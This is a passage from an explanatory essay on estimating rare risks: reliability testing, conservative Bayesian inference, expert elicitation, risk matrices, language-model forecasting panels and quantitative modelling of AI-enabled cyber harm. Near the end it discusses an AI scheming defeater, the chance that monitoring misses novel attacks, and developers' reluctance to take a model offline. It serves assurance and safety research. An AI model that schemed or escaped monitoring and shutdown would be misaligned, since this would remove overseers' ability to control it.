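This equals one half when t = t₀, so the system has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. To have an even chance of running for a billion hours without failure, it must first have run for a billion hours without failure. In their other example, an assessor wants an even chance of a million hours without failure but can test for only a thousand. This assessor essentially has to believe before the test begins that the system will last a million hours.

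Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system had a 1 in a billion probability of failing during a ten-hour mission, testers would wait over a million years to see a single failure with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Both papers considered whether testers could do better by fixing faults as they find them and projecting the improvement forward. The returns diminish because frequent faults appear early and rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini analysed data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

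Testing a system faster than it runs in service can save time when its inputs are infrequent. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testing to their standard would take about 16 months. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed would save no time.

Later writers often said the 1993 work set a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per demand. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, replied that they had never set one, since the limit depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. By then, cheap computing had made very large simulated test campaigns possible, but these make other doubts more important, such as whether the software that runs the tests works properly. The procedure for marking the results (the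 test oracle) must also be trustworthy, because if it accepts a whole class of wrong answers, running more tests won't reveal them.

Their basic conclusion had not changed, and requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was to fail on no more than one demand in a billion, compared with one in ten million for Sizewell B 20 years earlier.

### Adding confidence in the design

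The tests so far don't take into account how the system's developers built and checked it, although assessors usually know something about this. Assessors can use that knowledge in the formula that multiplies the probability that the system is faulty by the probability that it fails if it is faulty.

In the nuclear example, if testers are 90% confident that the system has no faults, they only need to show a bound of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. By the 3/n rule, this reduces the number of successful tests they need from about 3,000 to about 300.

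The same 90% does not bring the aviation target within reach. Testers would still have to show that a faulty system fails less than once in 100 million hours, which takes 300 million hours. Rushby concludes that no credible pair of values gives one in a billion per hour, and turns to the requirement behind that number, that nobody expects a catastrophic failure in the whole life of an aircraft type. If p is the confidence that the system has no faults and q is the probability that a faulty system fails on one flight, the probability of surviving n flights is

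p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ.

The second term shrinks as the number of flights grows, but the first does not. With p = 0.9, the system has at least a 90% chance of never failing, however long it operates.

Rushby notes that if regulators approved ten aircraft types on this basis, they could expect one to have faults. They therefore need some assurance that even a faulty type will survive for a while, and this has to come from flights that have already gone well. Using those flights requires a prior distribution for q, which states how probable each failure rate would be if the system were faulty. Few people could justify such a distribution to a regulator.

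Conservative Bayesian inference avoids the problem by using the distribution that gives the most pessimistic prediction. Bloomfield and Rushby rely on a result from Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, that in the worst case all the probability for a faulty system sits on a single value of q. After r flights without failure, the probability of surviving m more is then at least the smallest value, over all q, of

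[p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^(r+m)] / [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^r].

The top line is the probability of surviving both the past and the future flights, and the bottom line is the probability of surviving the past ones. A high value of q barely lowers the prediction, because a system that failed often would already have failed. A very low value also barely lowers it, because the system would probably survive the future flights too. The worst value lies in between, and is about 1 in 3,800 when p = 0.9, with 1,000 flights completed and 9,000 to come. A fault that rare has a 77% chance of not appearing in the first 1,000 flights and a 91% chance of appearing in the next 9,000.

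Working out the formula for different starting points shows how much depends on p:

| Prior confidence of no faults | No experience | Experience one-ninth as long as the period ahead | Experience as long as the period ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 83% |
| 90% | 90% | 93% | 97% |
| 99% | 99% | 99.3% | 99.7% |

Each entry is the worst-case probability of getting through the period ahead without a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby state that the method gives useful conclusions only if prior confidence is above 0.9, and that the prediction is then well above the floor set by p if past flights make up more than a tenth of the total. At exactly a tenth (the middle column), the improvement is modest, from 90% to 93%.

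Assessors can also apply the method to a single doubt, in which case "faulty" means containing that particular fault. Suppose they are 95% confident that the infusion pump's program contains no old debugging code. If the pumps have given 10,000 treatments without a failure of this kind, the worst-case probability of at least one in the next 10,000 is about 1.3%. After 100,000 such treatments, it would be about 0.2%. Both figures are well below the assessors' original 5% doubt, but they hold only if hospitals would have noticed the failures.

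The weak point is the prior confidence, p. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that it may be hard to reach 0.9 with their own conservative rules for combining confidence through an argument, so they expect people to settle the figure by overall judgement. The calculation is conservative about q, for which there is little evidence, but it uses whatever value of p the assessors supply. If they reached 90% by leaving out residual doubts, the result leaves them out too.

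### Newer versions of the method

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) relaxes some of these assumptions and shows how much they affect the results. The assessor states only how probable it is that the failure probability lies in each of several ranges, and the calculation assumes the worst within each range. The paper compares this with a conventional calculation that treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For a 99% probability that software handles its next 46 demands correctly, the conventional calculation requires 4,602 demands without failure. Keeping only the probabilities that the conventional calculation assigns to three ranges, and assuming the worst within each, raises the requirement to 46,861.

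They also allow for failures, which the simplest version of the method cannot do usefully. In that version, one failure proves that the system is faulty, and the worst case is then that it nearly always fails. An assessor who has seen one failure can still reach the target with three ranges, after 52,320 demands in total, but with only two ranges no amount of later success is enough. Salako and Muhammad defend this result by arguing that the assessor has given no reason to rule out the worst case. They also warn that these calculations treat successive demands as independent, and cite earlier work in which small departures from independence had a significant effect.

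Failures also differ in kind. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. It can intervene needlessly or miss a danger. If the monitor has made no mistakes, an assessor needs the same amount of data whether or not the log distinguishes these two errors, but after one mistake the distinction greatly affects how much data the assessor needs.

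A very sceptical assessor might believe that a good monitor only ever fails by missing dangers. If the log then shows a needless intervention, the assessor must conclude that the monitor is not good, and no number of later successes will restore confidence. If the log records only "failure", the assessor cannot draw that conclusion, and a finite run of successes is enough to restore confidence. The less detailed log therefore leads to the more favourable verdict, even though the assessor assumes the worst in both cases. The permanent loss of confidence comes from an extreme belief, and it disappears if the assessor grants that even a good monitor has a tiny chance of making each kind of mistake. But the example is still a good reason to record the kind of failure, and to distrust claims that an assessment is "conservative" when the data is coarse.

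### Severity and past losses

The severity of a failure is separate from its probability, and can vary from one occurrence to the next. Suppose that out of 100 overdoses from a faulty pump, 90 cause no lasting harm, nine cause an injury and one kills the patient. An assessor who enters "death" as the severity and multiplies it by the probability of an overdose will overestimate deaths a hundredfold, while one who enters the typical outcome will leave deaths out.

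It is better to give each level of harm its own likelihood, as the American aviation guidance that Rushby describes does. Its suggested targets per flight-hour are one in a billion for catastrophic failures, one in ten million for the next category, and one in 100,000 for the category below that. In the middle category, the crew may be too overloaded or distressed to do its job reliably.

Averages can be used to compare total harm, but a decision about a residual doubt should also consider the worst credible case, because an organisation or a community may not recover from it. Somebody has to decide what is credible. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) mentions the nuclear industry's "design basis", the worst environmental challenge that a system must be able to handle. A design basis gives engineers a definite requirement, but real events can exceed it. The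 tsunami that struck Fukushima in 2011 was far higher than the one the plant was designed to withstand.

Records of past losses are a natural source for estimates of both likelihood and severity, and they work well for harms that come in many small events. To show that public fear does not follow the statistics, Rushby lists typical annual deaths in the United States, including about 35,000 on the roads and none from air crashes or nuclear accidents. A typical year is a fair guide to the average for road deaths but a bad one for nuclear accidents, because nearly all the expected harm from nuclear accidents comes from atypical years.

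Statisticians call losses heavy-tailed when very large ones, though rare, are common enough to dominate the average. In an invented example, 999 of every 1,000 incidents with a software product cost $10,000 each and the other costs $1 billion, so the average cost is about $1 million. A company that has had 100 incidents has about a 90% chance of never having had the expensive kind. If it hasn't, the average in its records is $10,000, which is about a hundred times too low.

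By the 3/n rule, those 100 incidents are compatible with a probability of up to 3% for the expensive kind, and at 3% the average cost would be $30 million. Even this upper figure assumes that the worst loss is $1 billion, which the company cannot establish from its records.

Real losses usually vary continuously, and the Pareto distribution is a common model for heavy tails. If x₀ is the smallest loss, the probability of a loss above x is (x₀/x)^α, where a lower α means a heavier tail. The average loss is x₀ × α/(α − 1) if α is above 1, and infinite otherwise. With α = 1.5, the average is three times the smallest loss, and the largest 1% of events account for about a fifth of the total. With α = 1.1, the average is 11 times the smallest loss, and the largest 1% account for about two-thirds. A record of 100 events would contain about three losses above 10x₀ with α = 1.5 and about eight with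 α = 1.1, so an assessor could easily mistake one distribution for the other.

Actual losses are always finite, and a physical limit, such as the number of people on an aircraft, makes the average finite again. Where there is no obvious limit, an assessor should probably report the range of averages consistent with the record and state the worst credible loss separately. A long period without a large loss is only weak evidence that the risk is low. For example, Littlewood and Strigini mention that telephone switches in the American Bell system reportedly met their requirement of no more than three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

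### Whether the past represents the future

These calculations assume that the tests or past cases resemble future use, and critics can fairly object that they often don't. Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 1993 that a program's reliability can be stated only for a particular environment. The same operating system could be dependable at one site and troublesome at another, and nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another. But they knew of industrial projects where testers had imitated real use closely enough that their predictions held in later operation.

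That is harder for a frontier AI model because, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, the environment where people will use it is typically unknown. Suppose a developer tries 3,000 prompts and gets no harmful answer. The bound of 1 in 1,000 holds for prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts. If users ask different things, or try to provoke harm, the bound does not apply.

The same objection applies to experience with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that a development method's next project succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2) if all n previous projects succeeded and the assessor has no other information. Ten successes give 11/12, so the chance of failure is about 8%. They consider even this optimistic, because it assumes that the next project is like the others, and there is no accepted measure of similarity between software projects.

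However, discarding all evidence from other conditions would be wasteful. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) extends conservative Bayesian inference to a self-driving car that has operated safely in a city in winter and will now operate there in summer. In its numerical example, difficult conditions make up 14% of scenarios in winter and 9% in summer, so the assessor is 90% confident that the car is at least as safe in summer. Under this and a few other assumptions, 1,000 winter scenarios without failure can replace about 120 summer ones.

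An exchange rate of roughly eight to one seems a sensible answer to the objection, but it gets worse as winter evidence accumulates, because the 90% limits how much that evidence can contribute. The 90% also counts only the conditions that somebody has recognised as difficult. A car that copes with rain and darkness might still have trouble with low sun or crowds of cyclists, and comparing winter and summer weather would not reveal this.

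Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system for future work. Such changes are routine in software, often to fix a fault that a test has revealed. Salako and Muhammad cite an analysis by Littlewood and Wright that found it more conservative to keep counting the failure and the earlier successes, as if the fix had changed nothing, than to restart the tests from zero. Littlewood and Strigini warn of a worse case, in which a fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much less reliable it makes the system. The earlier successes are no evidence against that fault, because it did not exist when those tests were run.

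## Estimating likelihood and severity from expert judgement

When nobody has relevant records and no feasible test could supply them, assessors have to ask experts. Expert elicitation is a structured way of doing so. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, credit the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission with the first attempt to standardise the practice, in 1975. The commission found big differences between experts' opinions, which raised the question of how to check and combine them.

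Colson and Cooke consider expert judgement unnecessary when someone can observe the quantity, and inappropriate when no relevant science exists. It is best suited to questions that people could answer by measurement in theory but not in practice, such as how toxic a new substance is to humans. So the infusion pump's developers should not ask experts whether the executable contains old debugging code, because the developers can check that themselves. A better question for a panel is how often that code would cause an overdose in hospitals.

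### Running an elicitation

The organisers start with a question about harm that has a definite answer, such as "If the old debugging routine is in the executable, how many dangerous overdoses would it cause per million treatments?" They should define "dangerous" and test the wording on a few people first.

Background material can also skew experts' estimates. *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017), a review of research on expert judgement from several disciplines, warns that experts give more weight to whatever the briefing describes in most detail. If it has ten pages on nurses' mistakes and one on software, the experts will probably give more weight to nurses' mistakes. Letting experts look for information themselves reduces the problem.

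The panel should include people with the different kinds of knowledge the question needs, such as programmers, nurses and doctors for the pump, and some of them should come from outside the company. Barrett and colleagues point out that people who build a safety case are trying to show that the system is safe, which can distort their judgement even when they are honest. They mention an outside review of a missile defence system that discovered a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers having no strong inclination to confirm that the system was safe.

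Each expert then answers alone, and gives a range as well as a best guess. In the usual format, an expert who answers "2, 10 and 40 overdoses per million" thinks there is a 5% chance that the true figure is below 2, a 50% chance that it is below 10, and a 5% chance that it is above 40. Asking for the two ends of the range first helps, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it.

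The experts also answer calibration questions, which come from their own field and have answers that the organisers know or will soon learn. For the pump, one question could be how many dosing errors a particular hospital recorded last year. The experts don't need to know the answer, but their ranges should contain the truth about as often as they expect. If an expert gives 90% ranges for ten questions, about one true value should fall outside its range. According to Colson and Cooke, a well-calibrated expert would have three or more true values fall outside about 7% of the time, four or more about 1%, and five or more about 0.2%.

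Next, the experts discuss their reasons and revise their answers privately. Rae and Alexander think discussion can expose errors and spread information, but they warn that a correct risk estimate, unlike the answer to a riddle, is not obviously right once people hear it. Someone with a wrong estimate can be just as persuasive as someone with a right one. The organisers should therefore make sure that people with minority views explain them.

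Someone then combines the experts' answers. Averaging helps when the experts err in different directions. If the true figure is 10 and two experts say 4 and 20, they are wrong by 6 and 10, but their average of 12 is wrong by only 2. If they say 20 and 30, both are too high, and their average of 25 is wrong by 15, which is no better on average than picking one of the two answers at random.

The choice of average matters when combining experts' estimates of very small probabilities. Suppose one expert puts the probability of a death at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in a million. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 2,000, because the higher estimate dominates it. The geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is about 1 in 32,000. If the threshold of concern were 1 in 10,000, the doubt could stay in the case under the geometric mean but not under the arithmetic mean.

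Rae and Alexander treat disagreement between independent experts as a minimum for the uncertainty in the combined figure. A single average does not show this disagreement, so the record should contain each expert's answer and the reasons for it.

### Delphi and Cooke's method

In the Delphi method, experts give their estimates and reasons over several rounds. After each round, the organisers share everyone's answers, and the experts may revise their own, ideally moving towards agreement. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified version of Delphi.

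Roger Cooke's "classical model" combines the experts' answers mathematically and gives more weight to experts who did well on the calibration questions. Each expert receives two scores. The score for statistical accuracy is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, because a range as wide as 0 to a million nearly always contains the true value but is rarely useful. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and gives no weight to experts whose accuracy score is below a cutoff.

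Suppose three experts assess the leftover code in the pump, and the developer wants to know whether it would cause more than 10 dangerous overdoses per million treatments. The figures are invented, and the simplified accuracy score counts only how often the true value falls outside an expert's 90% range.

| Expert | Chance of more than 10 per million | Misses out of ten | Accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
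|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 5 | 0.002 | 3 | 0.006 | 0% |
| B | 10% | 3 | 0.07 | 2 | 0.14 | 18% |
| C | 45% | 1 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.65 | 82% |

With equal weights, the combined probability is 19%. With Cooke's weights and an accuracy cutoff of 0.05, it is

0.18 × 10% + 0.82 × 45% ≈ 39%.

Delphi could give a lower figure than either. If A, who has the worst record, argues confidently and C gives way, the three might revise their answers to 5%, 10% and 15%, which average 10%.

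There is good evidence that experts differ in how well they do this. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, analysed 49 studies on subjects such as volcanoes, invasive fish, and errors by pilots and air traffic controllers. Only about a quarter of the experts (133 of 516) had an accuracy score above 5%. To test whether luck explained the differences, they randomly reassigned the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If it did, the real panel's average accuracy should have beaten 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three studies, but it did so in 20.

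They also calculated the weights from about 80% of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weighting had a better combined score than equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result that lopsided would be less than one in a million.

But the advantage came from narrower ranges. Equal weighting had the higher average accuracy score on the test questions, 0.54 against 0.43. Cooke and colleagues consider the gain in information well worth this loss. Someone deciding whether to accept a residual doubt might disagree, because a range that misses the truth could lead them to accept a dangerous system, whereas one that is too wide creates extra work.

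The experts' weights can also depend heavily on a few calibration questions. In a study of melting ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for every possible omission of three questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0% to 100%.

Critics also question whether the scores measure the right skill. Rae and Alexander describe an objection by Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe that someone who knows little about a field but is good at expressing uncertainty may outscore a real expert who is overconfident. In the example, C could be that person. Cooke replies that the weights are meant to reward calibration, and that people who are well calibrated on the test questions should also be well calibrated on the real ones. The 49 studies support this only from one set of test questions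 to another, because most of the real questions couldn't be scored while their answers remained unknown.

Rae and Alexander favour simple averages, and found no evidence that complicated ways of combining opinions make forecasts more accurate. Cooke's results seriously challenge this view, though Cooke's own team produced them. Compared with a simple average of the experts' best guesses, combining their whole ranges with equal weights reduced prediction error by 29%, and performance weighting reduced it by 58%. A developer could reasonably calculate both the equal-weighted and performance-weighted estimates and check that each is below the threshold of concern.

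### Whether experts can judge rare risks

Rae and Alexander suggest three reasons why an expert might forecast better than other people: having information that others lack, understanding what causes the outcome, or being good at forecasting in general. For major accidents, they think only understanding the causes is likely to help much. There are too few past accidents to give experts useful private information, and people who estimate rare risks almost never find out whether they were right, so experience makes them more confident but not more accurate.

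In one study they cite, insurance underwriters who regularly worked with mortality data judged mortality risks only slightly better than lay people. The wider evidence is weak, however. They also cite a review of eight studies comparing experts with lay people, none of which measured whether anyone's estimates were accurate.

Thomson, Önkal and colleagues (2004) reported more encouraging results in *Aviation Risk Perception*, which compared expert helicopter pilots with candidate pilots matched for background and demographics. The experts' views of relative risk were closer to the true frequencies. This fits Rae and Alexander's account quite well, since pilots know how helicopters fail and hear about incidents. But ranking familiar hazards is easier than estimating the probability of one that has never occurred.

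So it matters what the panel has to judge. Rae and Alexander trust experts most when a few physical laws determine the outcome, as in modelling a fire or the load on a structure. They contrast predicting how a given rate of carbon dioxide emissions will affect temperature with predicting how governments will respond. A pharmacologist can probably say what a tenfold overdose would do to a patient. But Colson and Cooke warn that expertise in predicting behaviour may not exist, and a panel would need it to judge whether executives would take a profitable AI model offline in an emergency.

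Expert estimates of very small probabilities are also hard to check. Ten calibration questions can show that an expert's 90% ranges are too narrow, but they provide almost no evidence about whether events the expert calls one in a million are that rare. Rae and Alexander note that even the least demanding failure rates in standards for safety-critical systems are too low to demonstrate. They conclude that an expert who gives such a figure is really endorsing the design and the process behind it. If so, the estimate does little to resolve a residual doubt, because the expert's approval may rest on the argument that is in doubt.

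### How far raters agree

If people give very different answers to the same question, most of them must be wrong, though agreement does not prove that their estimates are accurate. In *Do experts agree when assessing risks?*, Karanikas and Kaspers report two studies they ran at a large European airline. In one, they used software to weight the judgements of 14 experienced pilots, and found that only four could reliably serve as experts. In the other, ten accident investigators rated the worst outcome, the most credible outcome and the level of risk for 12 real events. Their agreement was low to moderate, even though they had relevant experience and the events had already happened, which should make them easier to judge than a doubt about a new system.

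Giving assessors more time to think may not bring their ratings closer together. In *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, Ball and Watt (2013) studied ratings of hazards in public leisure activities. Assessors gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, and the ratings still varied widely after long reflection. Ball and Watt attribute the differences to worldviews and beliefs that the assessors seldom acknowledged.

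Small disagreements can have large effects when a method combines several ratings. Under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic safety, assessors rate a hazard's severity, how often drivers are exposed to the situation, and how easily they could control it. A table converts the three ratings into a level from D, which has the strictest development requirements, down to A, or into a level below A with no special requirements. A hazard with the worst rating on all three scales is at level D, but a second assessor who rates it one class lower on each scale would put it at level A.

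That second assessor need not be careless. Krisper (2021) points out in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that one exposure class covers situations that occur "a few times a year" for most drivers, and the next covers those that occur once a month or more for an average driver. Something that happens every two months doesn't clearly belong in either class. Assessors also have a reason to choose the lower class, because dropping from level D to level C halves the development effort, according to Krisper.

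Explicit rules can make experts' ratings more consistent. In *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017) gave international safety experts a set of rules for rating severity and controllability, revised the rules after a workshop, and reported less variation. They acknowledge that any gap in the rules leaves room for interpretation. Everyone who follows a wrong rule will also make the same mistake, and the paper cites an argument that prescribing one method makes results more comparable without making them accurate.

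### How a risk matrix can misrank doubts

Organisations often ask experts for categories instead of numbers and enter them in a risk matrix. One side of the matrix lists categories of likelihood, the other lists categories of severity, and each cell gives a level of risk such as "low", "medium" or "high". Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, observed that people were using risk matrices in areas as different as counterterrorism and highway construction, although little research had tested whether they improved decisions.

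Krisper retells one of Cox's examples, which uses a matrix from an American military standard. One system leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both leaks happen often enough for the top frequency category. The severity of a one-ounce leak is negligible, so its risk comes out as "medium". The ten-pound leak has a higher severity, so its risk is "high". But the small leaks add up to

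5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces,

or 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much as the large one. The matrix reverses the order because its top frequency category has no upper limit, so 840 leaks a week count the same as one. (If ten pounds at once would poison a stream and scattered ounces would evaporate, "high" might still be right for the large leak. The assessors would then need to explain this, because total weight would be the wrong measure of harm.)

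Risk matrices are most misleading when severe risks are rare and frequent ones are mild. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain Cox's argument with a matrix that has only two categories on each side. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 and divide at 0.5, and that frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. A risk with severity 0.4 then has frequency 0.35. Both values are in the lower category, so the matrix rates the risk "low", and severity times frequency is 0.14. A risk with severity 0.6 has frequency 0.15. The matrix rates it "medium", but the product is only 0.09. With these numbers, every "medium" risk is smaller than every "low" one, so ranking them at random would be more accurate.

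The more severe residual doubts may well tend to be the less likely ones, because nobody should leave a doubt in a safety case if it is both likely and severe.

Defenders reply that such reversals are rarer in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues tested a matrix on 12 infections that patients could catch from donated blood in Canada. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), as Cox's argument requires. The matrix still ranked the actual infections sensibly across categories, and the researchers found a reversal only after adding invented data points. They recommend using matrices to "inform, but not drive" decisions.

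This is only limited reassurance, because the "low" category included risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. The comparison also relied on severity scores, from 10 to 100,000, that the researchers had chosen themselves. By those scores, the Epstein-Barr virus, which most donors carried, was 900 times as great a risk as HIV. With different scores, the matrix might have done better or worse.

Another reply is to redesign the matrix. *Improving risk matrices* (2012) recommends logarithmic scales, which remove some of the faults. Suppose each category covers a tenfold range and the risk level is the sum of the two category numbers. If one cell contains risks from 0.1 to 10, a cell one level higher contains risks from 1 to 100, so the matrix can still put two risks between 1 and 10 in the wrong order. A cell two levels higher starts at 10, so the matrix can't reverse risks two levels apart.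 This only works if the end categories also have limits, unlike the top frequency category in the fuel example.

Wall (2011), in *The Trouble with Risk Matrices*, rejects another defence of matrices, that people have no data for anything better. Wall argues that choosing a category takes just as much subjective judgement, and would rather use experts to help build quantitative models. Someone who can't say whether a probability is nearer to 1% or 10% does seem to have little reason to be sure that it is "medium". A matrix may be good enough for separating trivial doubts from serious ones, but for doubts near the threshold, the assessors should at least write down the range each category covers.

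### Language models as the panel

Expert panels are expensive, and few people know both AI and a field such as cyber crime, so language models are a tempting substitute. Barrett and colleagues assessed the eight defeaters in the cyber misuse case with a Delphi panel simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The panel had 50 simulated experts in 40 roles, such as technology futurist and macroeconomist, with ten roles used twice. They also set the model to give unusually varied answers.

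In each round, every simulated expert gave a probability and saw a summary of the previous round. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure was a weighted average that favoured experts whose answers had changed little between rounds. This is a strange choice for a Delphi panel, whose members are supposed to change their minds when they hear good reasons. Cooke's method instead gives more weight to experts whose answers were right.

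The researchers tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, an online forecasting community. All the questions had known outcomes and appeared after December 1, 2023, while the model's training data ended in October 2023. On these questions the panel was better calibrated than the community. The researchers add that the comparison favoured the humans, who could use information from more than six months later.

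A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 40 of the 100 answers were "yes", a forecaster who said 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts wouldn't show which events were more likely. The panel tended to give less extreme probabilities than the community, so its calibration alone doesn't show that it could tell them apart.

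The panel's estimates for the defeaters (19% for scheming and 62% to 73% for the rest) are averages over ten runs of the whole process. The standard deviation between runs was only 4 to 7 percentage points, which the researchers present as a strength. This consistency shows that another team could repeat the procedure and get similar figures, but not that the figures are accurate. The 50 experts are the same model with different instructions, so they share its training data and its mistakes.

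It is also unclear what would make some of the estimates correct. A Metaculus question has a deadline and rules for deciding the answer. Defeaters such as "Serious attacks may stay undisclosed" (69%) and "Cyber risks may outpace monitoring" (71%) have neither, and the word "may" makes them almost impossible to refute. So success on Metaculus is weak evidence that these estimates are accurate, and the estimates are not probabilities of harm.

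GPT-4o-mini was a small model when OpenAI released it in 2024, and much more capable ones have since replaced it. A panel of newer models might forecast considerably better. To find out, researchers would have to test it on questions whose answers became known after the models' training ended, and rewrite the defeaters so that events could prove an answer wrong. Barrett and colleagues suggest mixing human experts with language models. The humans could supply recent or specialised information that the models lack.

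### Modelling the harm from AI misuse

Experts have little to reason from when asked for the probability of a whole catastrophe. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* compares such estimates to a forecast that there is an 80% chance aliens will land within ten years. Nobody would accept that forecast without seeing the evidence, and the essay argues that forecasts about AI should be held to the same standard.

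One response is to divide the path to harm into steps that experts can judge separately. The nonprofit SaferAI published a method for this in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Divide each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate.
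3. Estimate the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose indicators of how much AI could help, such as a model's scores on particular tests.
5. Ask experts how the quantities would change for a given score.
6. Combine the estimates into a distribution of possible harm.

For a cyber attack, experts estimate the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage from a successful attack. They follow the IDEA protocol and give a most likely value and a range for each quantity. A computer then draws values from the ranges many times (a Monte Carlo simulation) and records how the total damage varies.

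An invented example shows how the parts interact. Suppose 20 groups each make five attempts a year, an attack has four stages with a 50% chance of success at each, and a successful attack costs $2 million. The expected annual damage is

20 × 5 × 0.5⁴ × $2 million = $12.5 million.

If AI raises the chance of success at each stage to 60%, the damage more than doubles, to about $26 million. Someone judging the whole attack at once could easily miss how much a modest improvement at every stage increases the harm.

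Errors multiply in the same way. Suppose the experts' 90% range for each of the four stages is 40% to 60%. If the simulation draws the four values independently, high and low values partly cancel, and the 90% range for the whole attack spans a factor of a little over two. If the experts have misjudged attackers' skills in general, all four values will be wrong in the same direction, and the range should span a factor of about five. Murray and colleagues believe that ranges and simulation let them make high-confidence claims about overall risk. But a simulation reflects only the uncertainty that the experts state, and in Cooke's studies most experts' ranges contained the true value less often than they should have.

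Rae and Alexander found mixed evidence on whether dividing up a forecasting problem makes the answer more accurate. Dividing it lets specialists answer the parts they know, and some of their errors may cancel. But the division can be wrong, for instance if real attackers skip one of its stages.

Researchers have tried related approaches, several of which Murray and colleagues describe. An earlier project, also led by Murray, used the IDEA protocol to turn scores on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, into estimates of real-world risk. Another team drew on more than 12,000 incidents involving AI and asked experts which stages of an attack take at least a tenth of the attacker's resources. It then measured how much AI reduces the resources needed for those stages. For biological weapons, researchers have worked from hypothetical results. They assumed, for example, that AI enabled an extra 10%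 of science and engineering undergraduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and estimated how much more likely a lone terrorist would be to start an epidemic.

These estimates are hard to check against events. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on harm directly attributable to AI. Biological weapons are a partial exception, because the lack of recent attacks puts a loose upper limit on the risk. By the 3/n rule, 20 years without an attack would be compatible with a risk of up to 15% a year, and most of those years would provide no evidence about attackers with help from a capable model.

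Cyber attacks are frequent enough to offer a better test. If a model predicts that AI will increase annual damage tenfold and recorded losses barely change, something is wrong with the model. A prediction that damage will increase "significantly" is too vague to test this way.

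## Why assessment fails for novel hazards

Records, tests and expert panels can provide an estimate only if someone can describe the harm. While working on the cyber misuse case, Barrett and colleagues found a doubt about kinds of attack that nobody has seen yet. Assurance 2.0 still required them to assess the doubt's risk.

### The seven-day claim

The case began as a template in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) for arguing that a model isn't capable enough to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. The template divides attacks into conventional and novel ones. For conventional attacks, the developer writes scenarios that combine an attacker, a method and a target, such as an amateur who uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer then designs tests for each scenario, perhaps giving the model hacking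 exercises to check that its help would not raise an amateur to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

Novel attacks do not resemble known ones, so the developer may be unable to foresee them, let alone test for them. Goemans and colleagues suggest monitoring for such attacks after release instead. The developer would need evidence that the monitoring is adequate, a procedure for revising the safety case when monitoring reveals a new risk, and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. They note two defeaters, which they leave for a full safety case to resolve: harm might occur faster than the monitors could respond, and developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down. They add that nobody can effectively take an open-source model offline, because people can copy and redistribute it.

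Barrett and colleagues turned this outline into a specific claim, that it would take at most seven days to detect a novel AI-enabled attack and take the system offline. Three steps support the claim:

1. Monitoring detects all novel attacks within one day.
2. The developer revises the safety case within five days of detecting an attack.
3. The developer takes the system offline within one day of the top-level safety claim becoming false.

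The steps must also follow each other without delay. The details are hypothetical, and it seems odd to spend five of the seven days revising a document while the system stays online. The original template's emergency procedure is for risks that emerge quickly, so a real developer could presumably switch the model off first and revise the case later.

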